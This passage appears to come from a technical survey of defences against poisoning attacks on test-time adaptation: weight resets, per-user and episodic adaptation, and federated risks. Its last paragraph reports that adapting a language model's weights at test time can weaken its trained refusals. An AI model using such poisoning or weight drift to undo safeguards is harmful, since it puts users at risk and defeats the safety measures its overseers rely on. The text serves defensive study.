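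**Resets** remove damage from the weights, but an attacker can ruin the model again soon after each one. An attacker might also be able to suppress or provoke a reset triggered by entropy, though not one on a fixed schedule. In Su and colleagues' tests, CoTTA's random restoration of weights, used alone, lowered the errors under the two strongest attacks to 29.7% and 50.7%, but it added nothing once the other defences were in place.

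**Separating users' adaptations** gives each user a separate batch and a separate set of adapted weights, so a malicious user can spoil only their own copy. The copies take little storage when only the normalisation layers change, but each user supplies fewer images, so the statistics are less accurate. Episodic adaptation goes further by adapting to one input at a time. Wu and colleagues note that such methods avoid the risk altogether but usually perform worse than methods that use batches.

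Keeping a separate copy of the model for each user works only if nothing learned from one user reaches another. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) warns of new openings for attack in federated systems, where many devices help train a shared model and each adapts it to its own user. Separate copies also don't help when an outsider controls part of the input to a user's device, such as a sign in front of a car's camera.

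Keeping each user's copy of the model separate does not guarantee that the copy is safe. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that changing a language model's weights at test time can weaken refusals learned in training, even with ordinary prompts, so safety tests must cover the adapted model.
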